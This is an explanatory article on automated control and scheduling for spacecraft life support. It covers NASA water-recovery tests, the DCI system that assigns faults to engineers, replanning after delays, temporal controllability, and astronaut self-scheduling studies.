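After the first loss of bacteria in spring 2000, the water team assigned people to watch the control system around the clock. The resets then became more frequent over one weekend, so the team took both subsystems off automatic control and set the pumps and valves by hand. They had concluded that a pump or valve was far less likely to fail than the software that controlled it.

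This was a reasonable judgment at the time. A pump left at a fixed speed might drift from the ideal flow, but it would keep feeding the bacteria through a computer reset. Nobody yet knew why the computers were resetting, and the system could run for days between resets, so a day without one was little evidence that the problem had gone away.

The engineers eventually traced the resets to the power supply and replaced it. The staff still waited two weeks before restoring automatic control, and kept up the round-the-clock shifts until the software detected a real hardware failure in one of the pumps that served the bacteria.

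That one detection was weak evidence about the resets, because a working alarm for a failed pump does not show that the computers will stay up all night. Several weeks without a reset would be better evidence. But the night shift was there to notice failures, and its staff had now seen the software detect one.

The manager of the water team was cautious again in January 2001, when all four subsystems began running together. For the first two weeks, control engineers could monitor remotely during the working week, but a member of the test team had to be present overnight and at weekends. By the end of the month, the manager allowed fully unattended operation. Bonasso and colleagues concluded that automation has to outlast the hardware it controls. Their software had not caused the resets, but the people who lost their bacteria had no reason to distinguish a software fault from a power supply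 fault.

### A cleaning job that people missed

Halfway through the main test, the water staff asked for more automation. The biological processor had eight sets of coiled tubes lined with a film of bacteria. As the film thickened, it narrowed the tubes and raised the pressure. When a tube became blocked, more water flowed through the others and could tear healthy film off their walls.

Staff prevented this by turning the airflow through each tube up to its maximum for several minutes, until the excess film came away and the pressure fell. At first they could do this during working hours. As the film matured, the tubes needed cleaning more often, and staff had to come in at night and at weekends. Several times somebody forgot or was late, and a tube clogged. Eventually staff could not keep up with the cleaning even when nobody missed a session.

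The engineer in charge of the processor asked whether 3T's top tier could take over. The control group wrote a scheduler that ran once an hour:

1. It compared the pressure in each tube with the maximum that staff had set for that tube.
2. It ranked the tubes by this difference and by the time since each one's last cleaning.
3. It had the sequencer raise the airflow for a fixed period, just as a person would have done.

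Towards the end of the test, the scheduler was cleaning one tube an hour, day and night, or about three cleanings a day for each of the eight sets of tubes. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the team could not have kept the processor running through the second half of the test without the scheduler.

The task suited software because it was frequent and repetitive, and a pressure reading showed both when a tube needed cleaning and whether the cleaning had worked. People still chose the pressure limits. Near the end, air alone could no longer clear a few of the tubes, and staff had to release pressure through manual valves and clean a filter. Biswas and colleagues found that biological equipment was generally more likely than physical and chemical equipment to need a person to step in.

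### Jones's case against automated supervision

The space station's designers once expected to install software that would supervise the whole life support system. Jones writes that installing it proved "inadvisable" in the early 1990s, and that later plans to add it achieved little. The 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system still required automatic detection, isolation and recovery from faults. NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement. Once the equipment was in orbit, its problems led NASA to focus on making individual machines more reliable and easier to maintain.

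Jones's main explanation is that engineers have had little chance to practise. Carmakers refined automatic control over many generations of vehicles, and about a billion cars are on the road, but only one recycling life support system has operated in space. Its machines fail often and are hard to repair. Jones also cites Boulanger and Jones (2003), who argued that simple, low-level controls are adequate and that advanced ones add complexity without a clear gain in reliability. A large volume of cabin air also makes precise coordination less urgent, because it absorbs short-term changes in oxygen and carbon dioxide.

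A calculation by Jones and Kliss, in *Developing an Advanced Life Support System for the Flexible Path*, shows why they put reliability first. Suppose a life support system has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-day mission without a failure. Over 1,000 days its chance is

0.99^(1,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.37

so at least one failure is more likely than not. To reach 99% over the longer mission, the chance of failure on any given day would have to be about one in 100,000. Better scheduling cannot achieve that if the pumps wear out.

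*Space Station Freedom ECLSS*, an earlier study for the design that preceded the present station, argued that life support was well suited to automation because the equipment responds slowly, which gives software time to choose a strategy and diagnose faults. The water test supports this for routine work. Its valves took three or four seconds to turn, and its heaters took five minutes to warm the air. But the slow response also meant that engineers sometimes waited days or weeks to learn whether a change had helped.

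Much of the water test supports Jones. Simple rules and local shutdowns provided most of the control, and hardware kept failing. Staff could walk in with a replacement part, and nobody's life depended on the water. Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2005), in *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems*, judged routine control to be "well within the reach of current techniques", but said existing systems could not show effective recovery from serious anomalies.

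The test counts against Jones on one point, because it shows that automation can be worth having before the hardware is reliable. The machines were experimental and broke down about twice a month, yet the software freed people from night shifts and kept the bacteria alive when manual cleaning had failed. Jones accepts that automated scheduling saved operators' time in ground tests, and he expects systems with smaller storage tanks and more complete recycling to need more capable control. His objection applies much more strongly to a central supervisor for the whole station than to software that runs and protects one machine.

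### Results from 2025 and 2026

NASA's recent work follows Jones's priorities. *Integrated ECLSS Ground Testbed Development and Status for 2025* ranks the reliability of life support and the mass of its equipment and spares among the largest risks for missions beyond low Earth orbit. The station's own equipment can't fully show how reliable life support is, because a crew depends on it. Brown and colleagues likewise say the aim of testing new equipment in orbit is to prove its performance and reliability.

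Lockheed Martin's *Surviving Deep Space* describes laboratory tests in which pressure controls for the Orion spacecraft kept cabin gases within limits even during faults. This is the manufacturer's own account, and the tests came before engineers added the flight software, so they provide little evidence of how long that software could run unattended.

*Space AI* (2025) describes the most credible role for artificial intelligence in life support as forecasting demand, spotting unusual trends and recommending actions within a conservative control system. In that role, AI would have less authority than the sequencer used in 2001, which turned the valves itself.

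Other recent projects use simulation. *HabSim* (2025) models how fires, moonquakes and micrometeorite strikes would damage a habitat, and how repairs would proceed. *Full Loop Model Integration and What-if Scenario Simulations* (Gatti, Cimini and Audas, 2025) describes work on simulating all of MELiSSA, a European recycling loop built from bacteria, algae and plants. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona is still assembling a physical pilot plant of the loop, one compartment at a time, with animals in place of a crew.

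China has gone further with crewed tests. According to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, the Beijing Lunar Palace supplied a crew of four with air, water and food in closed operation for a year. An earlier test there lasted 105 days with three people. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that carbon dioxide ranged from 500 to 5,000 parts per million before settling below 1,000 after 60 days. The plants could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men, but they could keep up with one man and two women. These tests are better evidence about recycling than about unattended operation, because the residents were always there to tend the plants and fix the equipment.

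A person and a crop of peas shared a sealed habitat in Arizona in October 2025. The University of Arizona's *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats* explains that the team harvested the peas on the eighth day to measure how much carbon dioxide each plant had been removing. That measurement would help a planner decide how many plants a crew needs, but it did not test a planner.

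EDEN ISS, a German greenhouse in Antarctica, better shows how much work remains on site when specialists can monitor from a distance. *Crew time and workload in the EDEN ISS greenhouse in Antarctica* (2021) found that the on-site operators worked about four times as many hours in the 2019 season as the remote support team in Bremen. The German Aerospace Center's *From Antarctica to 'the Moon'* (2023) identified savings that could cut operating time by 40%. Even if all of those savings came from the on-site work, the people in Antarctica would still spend roughly twice as long on the greenhouse as the team in Bremen.

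## How does software assign an anomaly to a person?

Equipment can run unattended only if someone who can fix a fault learns of it. In earlier water tests, engineers checked the system for faults every few hours. The same group then built the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction system (DCI), which detects a fault, assigns it to an engineer and tracks whether that engineer has responded. The water laboratory began using it in January 2004.

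The laboratory's control engineers had other projects and dealt with the water equipment only when something went wrong. The developers expected astronauts to work much the same way. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe a crew that spends most of its time on tasks such as science and is "on call" for problems the automation cannot handle.

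### One plan, and an agent for each person

DCI gives each engineer a personal software agent called Ariel. The agent tracks its user's role, schedule, current task and location, and passes messages between that person and the rest of the software. One central planner, the same program the group had used in 3T, assigns tasks to everyone.

Schreckenghost and colleagues chose a single plan because it helps prevent conflicting commands, avoids overloading anyone and makes it easier to hand work between people and software. They decided against teams that regroup freely according to skill. They observed that people and control agents in space operations are too specialised to swap jobs, except between closely related roles such as an engineer and that engineer's backup. If the central planner stops, nobody receives new assignments, so the team still needs another way to coordinate.

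The personal agents exist because people do not treat a plan as software does. A control agent acknowledges every instruction and starts each step as soon as it can. A person who accepts a plan intends to carry it out, but decides how and when, and may start a task without telling anyone. Martin and colleagues add that people would find frequent queries from a planner burdensome and would struggle to read its output, a branching tree of tasks for the whole group. DCI converts this tree into an ordinary daily schedule for each engineer, and converts the information the agent gathers about the engineer's progress into a form the planner can use.

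An earlier project, Electric Elves, gave university staff and students similar agents, which tracked where people were and rescheduled meetings when someone was late. Those agents helped people coordinate with one another, but DCI's agents also had to connect people to software running a machine.

### Prime, Backup and Coordinator

Three roles determined who had to respond to an anomaly in the water laboratory. The Prime engineer went to the laboratory to deal with any anomaly the control software could not fix. The Backup took over if the Prime could not respond. The Coordinator, who knew the equipment best, was responsible for its overall health and could stand in if both others were unavailable. The Prime and Backup changed every week, while the same person was always Coordinator.

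Naming one engineer as Prime reduces the chance that everyone will leave a fault to somebody else. It also makes the first response depend on reaching that person, so DCI's rules for sending notices matter as much as its planner.

### From a fault to a notice

The most critical anomaly DCI could detect was a loss of communication, which suspends the control software until a person resets it. *Helping Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2003) traces such a fault through a prototype the group was developing with a simulation of the water system.

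Two programs search the equipment's data for events. One detects simple events, such as a reading that crosses a limit or a warning that the control agent has marked as critical. The other recognises patterns that develop over time, using software that Fitzgerald, Firby and Phillips describe in *Complex Event Pattern Recognition for Long-Term System Monitoring*. To detect that the laboratory's water polisher has started up, for example, it checks that air and water begin to flow, then that an ultraviolet lamp comes on, and then that the flow of incoming air increases. Both programs run separately from the control agent so that searching for events doesn't slow the agent's time-critical work.

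When either program finds an event, it sends a message to every engineer's agent. The message includes the event's urgency and importance. Each agent then compares it with a set of rules, which Schreckenghost and colleagues call notice specifications. A rule has a condition, such as "this event is a communications fault", and a directive for presenting the event to the engineer. The directive sets:

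- when to present it: immediately, when the engineer is available, or only if the engineer looks in the archive
- how conspicuous to make it: enough to interrupt, enough to notice without being distracted, or no special emphasis
- which channels to use: the DCI display, a queue for the next login, email or a pager

The software can choose a channel based on whether the engineer is logged in. Under one rule, an urgent event appears at once on the DCI display if the engineer is online. If not, the software pages the engineer and queues the notice for later. When several rules match the same event, the agent uses their most urgent and most conspicuous settings and every channel they specify. Overlapping rules therefore interrupt the engineer too much rather than too little, which is annoying but safer.

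When the water system has a serious fault, the Prime gets a conspicuous notice. The Backup's agent only logs the event, so the Backup can keep working. When the roles change, each agent loads the rules for its user's new role.

The organisation writes these rules. Engineers can add preferences but cannot override what their role requires, so they cannot silence a critical alarm that they find inconvenient. However, a badly written rule affects everyone who holds the role. During the laboratory test, the notices became reliable only after the developers tuned the rules to reach the right people.

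### From a notice to a repair task

DCI's planner makes the Prime responsible for fixing a fault by inserting a repair task into the Prime's schedule as the next thing to do. A notice alone only tells an engineer about the fault. The task appears in red, and the schedule icon on the engineer's screen flashes and makes a sound. The laboratory used the planner mainly to assign repairs.

For routine tasks such as meetings, DCI requires no acknowledgement. Repairs are time-critical, so the Prime has to confirm that they have received the task and agree to do it. In the prototype demonstration, the Prime was offline and didn't answer the page. His agent repeated the request with more urgency and, when he still didn't reply, reported the task as failed. The planner then reassigned it to the Backup, who was online and accepted. She travelled to the laboratory, read a summary of the fault and fixed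 it. Her agent notified her when the water system had returned to normal.

### How the software tracks the repair

An acknowledgement shows only that someone intends to do a task. For the rest, DCI relies on activity tracking, which means working out from other evidence whether a person has started or finished. Martin and colleagues rank the evidence from strongest to weakest:

1. Data from the equipment show the effects of the person's actions.
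2. The person did the task through a computer that recorded it.
3. The person has moved to the place where the task should happen.
4. The scheduled time has come or gone, and the person has looked at the task in the schedule.

The weakest evidence may be enough for a routine task, but a critical task needs stronger evidence. If an engineer with a repair task enters the water laboratory, DCI infers that the repair has begun, although the engineer may still be looking for the cause. Normal equipment readings are much better evidence that a repair succeeded, and in the demonstration these readings ended the Backup's visit.

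The location data had gaps too. The prototype located people by satellite positioning outdoors and by their logins at fixed computers indoors. As a reading aged, the software treated it as less precise, so an engineer's recorded location might widen from an office to the whole space centre and then to Houston. Satellite positioning did not work inside buildings and would not work in a spacecraft, so the developers planned to use the strength of wireless network signals instead.

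In the laboratory, DCI relied on logins and logouts alone. When an engineer logged in at two places and then logged out of the second, the software wrongly moved her back to the first. The developers changed it so that logging out at one place logged a user out everywhere.

Login data could also lead the software to choose the wrong channel. An engineer who walked away from a desk without logging out would still count as online until the session timed out. If the software paged only offline users, an urgent notice would then appear on a screen nobody was looking at. The group later decided to send critical notices through several channels at once, which reduces this risk. In another paper, Schreckenghost and colleagues accept that activity tracking is "never entirely accurate" and describe a way for people to correct the software's record.

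### Summaries for someone who arrives late

When an engineer reaches the laboratory an hour after a fault, the current readings may no longer show how it began. DCI therefore records the sequence of events and organises it into a summary that the engineer can expand for more detail.

Schreckenghost and colleagues give an example from November 2004, when the water polisher went into its protected state. The top level of the summary showed that air and water had stopped flowing, the ultraviolet lamps had gone off, and either air flow or water pressure had then dropped. Opening the next levels showed that all three lamps were off and that the pressure drop had come first. A plot of the readings showed that water pressure fell below its threshold about seven minutes before air flow fell below its own. The summary also displayed, in grey, events that can occur in this kind of shutdown but had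 not this time, which makes shutdowns easier to compare.

A separate list showed notices in time order. An engineer could see from one such list that a test had begun on Monday evening, that the system had shut down early the next morning because its feed tank was empty, and that it had restarted at 7:04. Users could search archived notices by time, category or words in the subject line.

These summaries are most useful for situations that experts have already described, because someone has to define each pattern before the software can recognise it. If the fault is a new kind, the latecomer may have to piece together separate notices and logged readings. The developers had designed a tool to let engineers set up temporary monitors during an unusual situation, but the 2003 prototype did not include it. They kept revising the event definitions during the laboratory test as users asked for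 different information and the test procedures changed.

### The test that began in January 2004

The group tried DCI on the post-processor, the water polisher from the earlier four-machine system. The tests compared different fillings for its ion exchange beds. Each test lasted 8 to 72 hours, and the laboratory completed seven in the first few months. DCI kept running between tests, when a fault was less urgent.

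Before DCI, the engineer on duty checked the system every three or four hours. He looked first at diagrams of the system's current state, then at tables of logged data if something seemed wrong, and went to the laboratory if he needed more information or had to make a repair.

The first real fault after DCI went into service came the same day, 28 January 2004. It was the early-morning loss of communication that the Prime missed because his pager's battery was dead. He learned of it when he arrived at 9:00, three and a half hours after the software had tried to page him. People who reached the laboratory before him had noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't telephone him because they assumed the page had already reached him.

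The new alarm had therefore discouraged a phone call that might have worked. The group bought more pagers and reminded staff to call even when the software had sent a page. Schreckenghost and colleagues call the problem over-reliance on automatic paging and recommend keeping older coordination methods that work well.

The system raised two more loss-of-communication alarms, on 25 February and 7 April, and both were false. The Coordinator could set off this alarm by accident while working on the control system. The Prime learned to check everyone's location on a display before responding. If the Coordinator was in the laboratory, the Prime phoned to ask whether the fault was real.

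The developers count this as a success for DCI in distinguishing false alarms from real ones. The software provided useful information, but the engineer needed the phone call to determine whether the alarm was real, because a real fault could also occur while the Coordinator was there. The Coordinator would usually fix such a fault on the spot.

### The March drills

The group also staged two faults to test the software and the engineers. On 2 March the engineers knew exactly when the fault would occur, but the repair still needed more time than the planner had allowed, because some of them had to travel from offices outside the space centre. The group found that travel could take up to half of the time needed for a task.

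On 4 March the engineers did not know when to expect the fault. The testers chose a time when the Prime was in an important meeting at the space centre and the Backup was in a meeting elsewhere. The team still resolved the problem in around an hour.

This drill showed that the pager messages made little sense to someone who could not see the rest of the information in DCI. The group concluded that a message should include the task's name and the reason the engineer received it, such as the fault or the Prime's failure to respond.

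The group also began work on letting engineers accept or decline a task by pager. Without that option, an engineer who read the page in a meeting but couldn't get online had to let the time limit expire, even if he knew he could not go. The group was considering choosing a responder based on who was available when the fault occurred, instead of always starting with the Prime.

### Did response time fall from ten hours to under one?

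*Multi-Agent System for Managing Human Activities in Space Operations* (Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2006) reports that DCI ran around the clock for 20 months and cut the engineers' response time from up to ten hours in previous tests to under an hour.

Automatic alerts could plausibly help engineers notice faults much sooner. Without them, a fault that began soon after the last evening check could go unnoticed until morning, and any alarm that reached the engineer would shorten that wait.

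The published details give much weaker support for the size of the reduction. By spring 2004, DCI had encountered one real loss of communication, and the Prime had taken three and a half hours just to learn of it. The unannounced drill took about an hour in total, but it came only two days after the announced one, so the engineers may have been unusually alert. At that point, Schreckenghost and colleagues called their evidence that DCI could shorten recovery from anomalies "anecdotal".

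Their later account of the first year makes the claim harder to accept. Giving everyone a pager had solved the shortage of pagers, but engineers who had no other use for one forgot to carry it, turn it on or change its battery. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that these lapses delayed awareness of important notices, sometimes by as much as ten hours. The longest delays with DCI were therefore as long as those reported for the tests before it.

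The figure of under an hour could still be right for faults where the page got through, or for the later months of the run, after the group had decided to look into alternatives such as mobile phones. But it cannot be the maximum delay for the whole 20 months if, during the first year, some engineers took ten hours to learn of a problem.

The difference between a typical delay and the longest one matters here. Suppose that nine pages out of ten get through and lead to a response in one hour, while a missed page means a ten-hour wait. The average delay is then

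0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 hours

That average is shorter than the old maximum of ten hours, but one fault in ten would still wait as long as before. The bacteria in the earlier water processor could survive only five or six hours without feed, so they would probably have survived the average delay in this example but could have died after a single missed page.

The comparison also does not show how much the planner and the personal agents contributed. The earlier tests had no automatic alert, so a much simpler program that paged one engineer whenever the control software stopped might have produced most of the same improvement. A dead battery would have made that program fail in the same way. The 4 March drill is the best evidence that DCI's other features helped, because the software had to handle two busy engineers in different places. A convincing test would compare DCI with a plain alarm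 over many faults and count both missed and successful pages.

DCI's users could miss an alarm for ten hours, so *Aiding Supervision of Automated Life Support Systems* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) goes too far in saying that the system "ensures safe, effective operations". The weak point was the last step, getting the alert from the pager to the person. The software itself became fairly dependable. From June 2004 to January 2005 it ran for 11 days on average between restarts, which usually took less than ten minutes.

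Some of the laboratory's delays would be shorter in space. A crew in a small habitat would not have to drive in from another site, so someone could get to the equipment much sooner once an alarm reached them. But they would also have less time to respond. A crew member in the simulated Gateway module would have roughly three hours with the fans off, and the Prime took longer than that to notice the first real fault in the water laboratory.

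## What happens to the plan when someone is late?

Suppose an astronaut is due to start changing a water filter at 10:00. The job takes 40 minutes, and the water processor has to restart at noon. At 10:20 the software still has no evidence that anyone has begun.

The planner can wait, because a start at 11:20 would still leave enough time. It can also send a reminder, which does little harm unless it interrupts something more important. If neither works, the plan has to change. The planner can assign the filter change to another qualified person, or move the restart and the tasks that depend on it to the afternoon. It can also drop the goal of processing water that day, and the crew can drink stored water. If running with the old filter could damage the processor, the control agent should put the processor in its protected state before the planner revises the schedule.

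When a task on the International Space Station runs far over its time, the flight director decides what happens to the rest of the day, with advice from the planners and the teams affected, according to *Enabling astronaut self-scheduling using a robust advanced modelling and scheduling system* (Saint-Guillain, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2023). The activity can go to an astronaut with time to spare, replace something less important, or move to another day. Planners staff a console around the clock and rework the next day's timeline while the crew sleeps.

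A delay in one task can disrupt people who are on schedule. In *Peer-to-peer planning for space mission control*, Barreiro, Jones and Schaffer give the example of the station dumping water overboard. Controllers lock the solar arrays during a dump to protect them from damage. If the water drains slowly, they normally extend the dump by at least one orbit, or 92 minutes. In the example, this extension leaves the batteries below the required level of about 85%, the power system cuts off some less essential equipment, and astronauts can't run the experiments that need it. Barreiro and colleagues built a prototype that passed such changes between a power planner and a crew planner, so that controllers could see the conflict before the crew reached it.

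### Handing a repair to the Backup

In the water laboratory, when the Prime did not answer a page about a repair, DCI passed the repair to the Backup and notified both of them. Without the notice, a Prime who read the page an hour late might drive to the laboratory and start work on equipment that the Backup was already repairing.

The Coordinator could also trigger replanning remotely, either by updating the current plan or by discarding it and building a new one. Engineers used this mostly for the weekly change of roles. It also helped with a planner fault that tended to put duplicate tasks in people's schedules the day after a loss of communication. Until the developers could fix this, according to Schreckenghost and colleagues, the Coordinator ran a plan update by hand that morning to clear the duplicates.

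### Plan reconciliation

An astronaut who seems late may have finished the task without telling the software. Software that infers from an astronaut's location that a task is done can make the opposite error, such as recording a filter as changed when the astronaut only came into the module to fetch a tool.

Schreckenghost and colleagues were developing plan reconciliation, a way for people to correct these errors. A crew member can change the record of a task to "complete" or "not complete". The planner leaves completed tasks out of the next plan and reschedules the others. It finds a new time for a task immediately unless the software had already marked the task complete, in which case it waits until the end of the day.

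Wrongly recording a task as finished does more harm than wrongly recording it as unfinished. Nobody will do the task, and the planner may start other work that depends on it, whereas the opposite error leads to an unnecessary reminder or a wasted trip. Yet the design is slower to correct the more dangerous error. Waiting until evening avoids disturbing the rest of the day's plan, which is reasonable for many routine tasks but would be too late for the filter, because the processor restarts at noon. It would be safer to replan at once whenever another task due that day depends on the corrected one.

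### How long can the software wait for an answer?

Before handing a repair to somebody else, the software has to decide how long to wait for the first person. A response-time budget gives an upper limit. Assume that the bacteria in a water processor survive 300 minutes without feed, roughly the low end of what engineers saw in the water laboratory. Detecting the fault takes 5 minutes, and we can allow 45 minutes for travel and 60 for the repair. That leaves

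300 − 5 − 45 − 60 = 190 minutes

for calls that nobody answers. With two people on the list, the software can wait up to 190 minutes for the first before it calls the second. With three people there may be two unanswered calls, so each can last up to 95 minutes.

These limits hold only if the last person on the list answers immediately. If that person may also take the full time to reply, the limits fall to 95 minutes with two people and about 63 with three. Even then, a repair that uses all the available time finishes just as the bacteria begin to die. A team would do better to wait only 15 minutes for each reply. With three people, the repair would then finish after 5 + 15 + 15 + 45 + 60 = 140 minutes, even if the first two never answered. However, the software would sometimes call out a Backup when the Prime was about to reply.

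The same arithmetic shows why a check every four hours is too infrequent for this equipment. If the fault begins just after a check, the next one comes 240 minutes later, and the repair finishes after

240 + 45 + 60 = 345 minutes

which is 45 minutes too late. Checks would have to be no more than 195 minutes apart. Automatic paging does not help if the page fails. The dead pager of January 2004 delayed the Prime's awareness by 210 minutes, and with the same travel and repair times the work would have finished after 315.

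A longer list of names helps only if people miss calls for independent reasons. Three engineers in the same meeting, or with pagers on the same failed network, are little better than one. Reducing the other terms may be more useful. An engineer who can restart the pump remotely saves the 45 minutes of travel, and a protected state that keeps the bacteria fed makes the deadline much less urgent.

### Planning around a task of unknown length

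The budget uses fixed times for travel and repair, but a person may take 20 minutes over a job one day and an hour the next. Planners can represent this with a simple temporal network. The network contains time points, such as the start and end of a task, and limits on the gap between pairs of points. For two points x and y, a limit has the form

shortest gap ≤ y − x ≤ longest gap

The network is consistent if there is at least one set of times that satisfies every limit.

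Consistency is enough only if the planner can choose when every event happens. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) points out that a planner may be able to decide when an action starts but not when it ends. *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (2011) describes an extension that Vidal and Fargier introduced in 1999, in which some gaps are "contingent". The planner knows the shortest and longest a contingent gap can be, but learns its actual length only when the task ends.

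Suppose a person starts a job at minute 0 and finishes it between minute 20 and minute 60, and a valve must move within 10 minutes after the job ends. If the person finishes at minute 20, the valve has to move by minute 30. If they finish at minute 60, it has to move between minutes 60 and 70. No fixed time satisfies both, so a planner that schedules the valve in advance will sometimes move it too early or too late. Allowing the valve to move up to 10 minutes before the job ends doesn't help, since it would still have to move by minute 30 in the first case and no earlier than minute 50 in the second. The planner can meet the requirement every time by waiting for the person to report that they have finished, then moving the valve.

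Researchers describe how well a plan copes with such tasks by its controllability, which has three main forms:

- **Strong:** one fixed timetable works however long the tasks take.
- **Dynamic:** the planner can choose each time as it goes along, using only what has already happened.
- **Weak:** there is a timetable for every possible set of durations, but the planner may need to know the durations in advance.

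The valve plan is dynamically controllable but not strongly controllable. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows* (2015) gives a precise condition for dynamic controllability. If two situations have been identical so far, the planner must make the same choice in both, so it cannot rely on knowledge of the future.

Weak controllability is much less useful in practice. Suppose a heater has to start between 10 and 15 minutes before a person finishes a job. Choosing a start time is easy if the job's duration is known in advance, but 10 minutes into the job, nobody can tell whether it will take 20 minutes or 60. The planner needs a signal before the job ends, such as a report from the person when about 15 minutes of work remain. Procedures that require close coordination between people and machines may therefore need a reporting step in the middle of the job as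 well as at the end.

The mathematics also assumes that the planner is notified as soon as each task ends. An astronaut who finishes at minute 25 but doesn't report it until minute 50 has broken the valve rule, even though the planner followed it correctly. A reminder at minute 60 would come too late. It would be safer to use a sensor that detects when the job is done, or to make moving the valve the last step of the astronaut's procedure.

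Deadlines raise a similar problem. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) sets each job's deadline by adding an allowance to the shortest time the job could take. The allowance is the largest total overrun any job could have, and a proof shows that with a smaller allowance at least one job could miss its deadline. For a single job of three tasks that take 20 to 60 minutes each, the shortest time is 60 minutes and the overrun could reach 120, so the deadline has to be 180 minutes. Allowing for the worst case on every job would leave a crew idle for long periods on most days. A job could still miss its deadline if a task took longer than its supposed maximum.

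Other software estimates how likely a plan is to succeed. Saint-Guillain and colleagues give an example with four tasks that share one piece of equipment. The tasks fit into a single day in the order A, B, C, D if everything goes well. But C has to happen on the same day as A, so the plan fails if A overruns and pushes B and C to the next day. The order A, C, B, D takes an extra day but almost always works. A planner that uses only expected durations would choose the first order.

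The same paper criticises the common practice of "what-if" analysis, in which planners work out a good schedule for each of the best, average and worst cases. Each schedule may work if its case comes true, but on the morning nobody knows which case they are in. What-if analysis therefore tests only weak controllability and underestimates the risk.

### Repairing the plan or starting again

Once someone is too late for the old plan to work, the planner can either build a new one from scratch or repair the old one with as few changes as possible. A new plan may be better in theory, but people will already have prepared for the old one by collecting tools, agreeing on who uses the airlock and deciding when to sleep.

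Fox and colleagues called the similarity between an old plan and its replacement "plan stability". Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, cites one set of their tests in which repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the plan, while full replanning changed 66.0%. An astronaut following the fully replanned version would have to relearn most of what came next. Barreiro and colleagues report that any change to the space station's short-term plan needs approval from at least three people, and that planners count a stable schedule as part of the crew's quality of life.

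Tewari proposes a way to decide between the two. Every plan has some value, and every change to it carries a "stability price", which stands for the trouble it causes other people. Let p be the price of one changed task. Suppose that repair changes 2 tasks but leaves a plan worth 5 units less than the best one available, while full replanning finds the best plan and changes 12 tasks. If computing costs nothing, repair is better when

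5 + 2p < 12p

or when p is more than 0.5. If nobody else depends on the plan, p is zero and the planner should start again. Tewari concludes that as computing gets cheaper, other people's reliance on a plan becomes the only reason to keep it.

Under the model, the software should abandon the goal if the repaired plan and the best new plan both have a lower net value than an alternative, such as handing the problem to a person.

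How far a delay spreads depends on how the tasks are connected. In a plan of ten tasks that must happen one after another, if one task chosen at random fails, the planner must recheck an average of 5.5 tasks, including the failed one. If the same ten tasks form two separate chains of five, the average falls to 3, and if they are all independent it is 1. Tewari's theory therefore favours repair for loosely connected plans and full replanning for long chains. It also suggests that planners should avoid starting a long chain with a task that often runs late.

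Tewari checked these results by computer, not with crews. The operator has to choose the stability penalty, which would be hard to measure. Moving an astronaut's exercise session by ten minutes and moving their sleep by three hours each count as one change, but they should not carry the same penalty. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) treats keeping commitments to others as a separate aim from making few changes. Moving one airlock booking that three people rely on could upset more people than rearranging five of somebody's solo tasks.

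Recent repair programs differ in what they are designed to preserve. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines three that work on hierarchical plans, the kind the Johnson group's planner builds. Two, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER, are designed to confine changes to the smallest possible part of the plan. The third, REWRITE, keeps the steps people have already carried out but isn't designed to limit changes to the rest. It also requires the complete sequence, including those earlier steps, to be one that the planner's library could have produced from the start.

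That requirement can be too strict. If a crew member has completed two steps of one repair method when a part breaks, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER may switch to a second method. REWRITE would reject the combination if the library contains no method that begins with those two steps. But engineers may never have checked that the second method is safe to use when the first is half finished. For life support equipment, a person should probably approve such a switch unless the procedure already allows for it.

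### Astronauts who make their own schedules

People accept changes to their schedule more easily when they make the changes themselves. They are also the first to know when a task is running late. On a mission to Mars, a crew could not wait for planners on Earth to rearrange an afternoon's tasks.

Schedules are difficult to revise because they have many constraints and astronauts are not trained planners. In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (2021), researchers had novices build spaceflight timelines with different numbers and types of constraints. Saint-Guillain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people are poor at solving such problems by hand.

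NASA has studied the question with Playbook, a program in which crew members move activities around a timeline and see when they break a rule. *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)* describes five sessions with one astronaut, from a trial NASA began on the space station in 2017. The trial examined whether a crew could make and carry out a plan in reasonable time, whether being close to the work made their planning more efficient, and whether they were more satisfied. Results from one volunteer can show that self-scheduling is possible in orbit, but not how well most astronauts would do it.

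Larger studies have taken place in HERA, a sealed habitat at Johnson Space Center where volunteers live through simulated space missions. In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA’s HERA Campaign 6*, Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025) studied 16 people on four missions, who each used Playbook to schedule a day for the whole crew. Half had two extra aids. One marked the parts of the timeline where an activity could not go, and the other suggested a change that would fix a broken rule. People with the aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer rules. The aids look promising, but with so few participants, neither difference was statistically significant.

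*Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) gives preliminary results from the same campaign on what crews did when rescheduling was optional. Crews moved one in four of the activities they were free to move. About half of the changes in start time were 30 minutes or less, about a third were 10 minutes or less, and about a sixth were 5 minutes or less.

Crews made many of these changes in response to how the day was going. They started later activities early, postponed activities that were due immediately, or slightly adjusted ones still to come, much as plan reconciliation was meant to let them do. A planner that treated every five-minute delay as a failure and rebuilt the day would have interfered with these corrections. A better planner would find a schedule that breaks no rules and leave the crew free to make small changes within it.

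Scheduling takes time too. NASA gave each HERA crew 75 minutes to schedule one day, and Marquez estimates that a crew with the software aids could do it in under an hour. Crews also had four half-hour meetings to discuss their preferences, and Marquez now recommends meetings of 15 to 20 minutes every week or two. How often people rescheduled varied between missions and between crew roles, and neither age nor personality explained the difference.

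Another group of volunteers relied more heavily on software. Saint-Guillain and colleagues followed eight people who spent 12 days at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah in 2022. Each had a research project, and some projects needed several people or shared equipment. The volunteers entered their tasks and constraints into a program called Romie, which searched for a schedule likely to succeed even if tasks took longer than expected.

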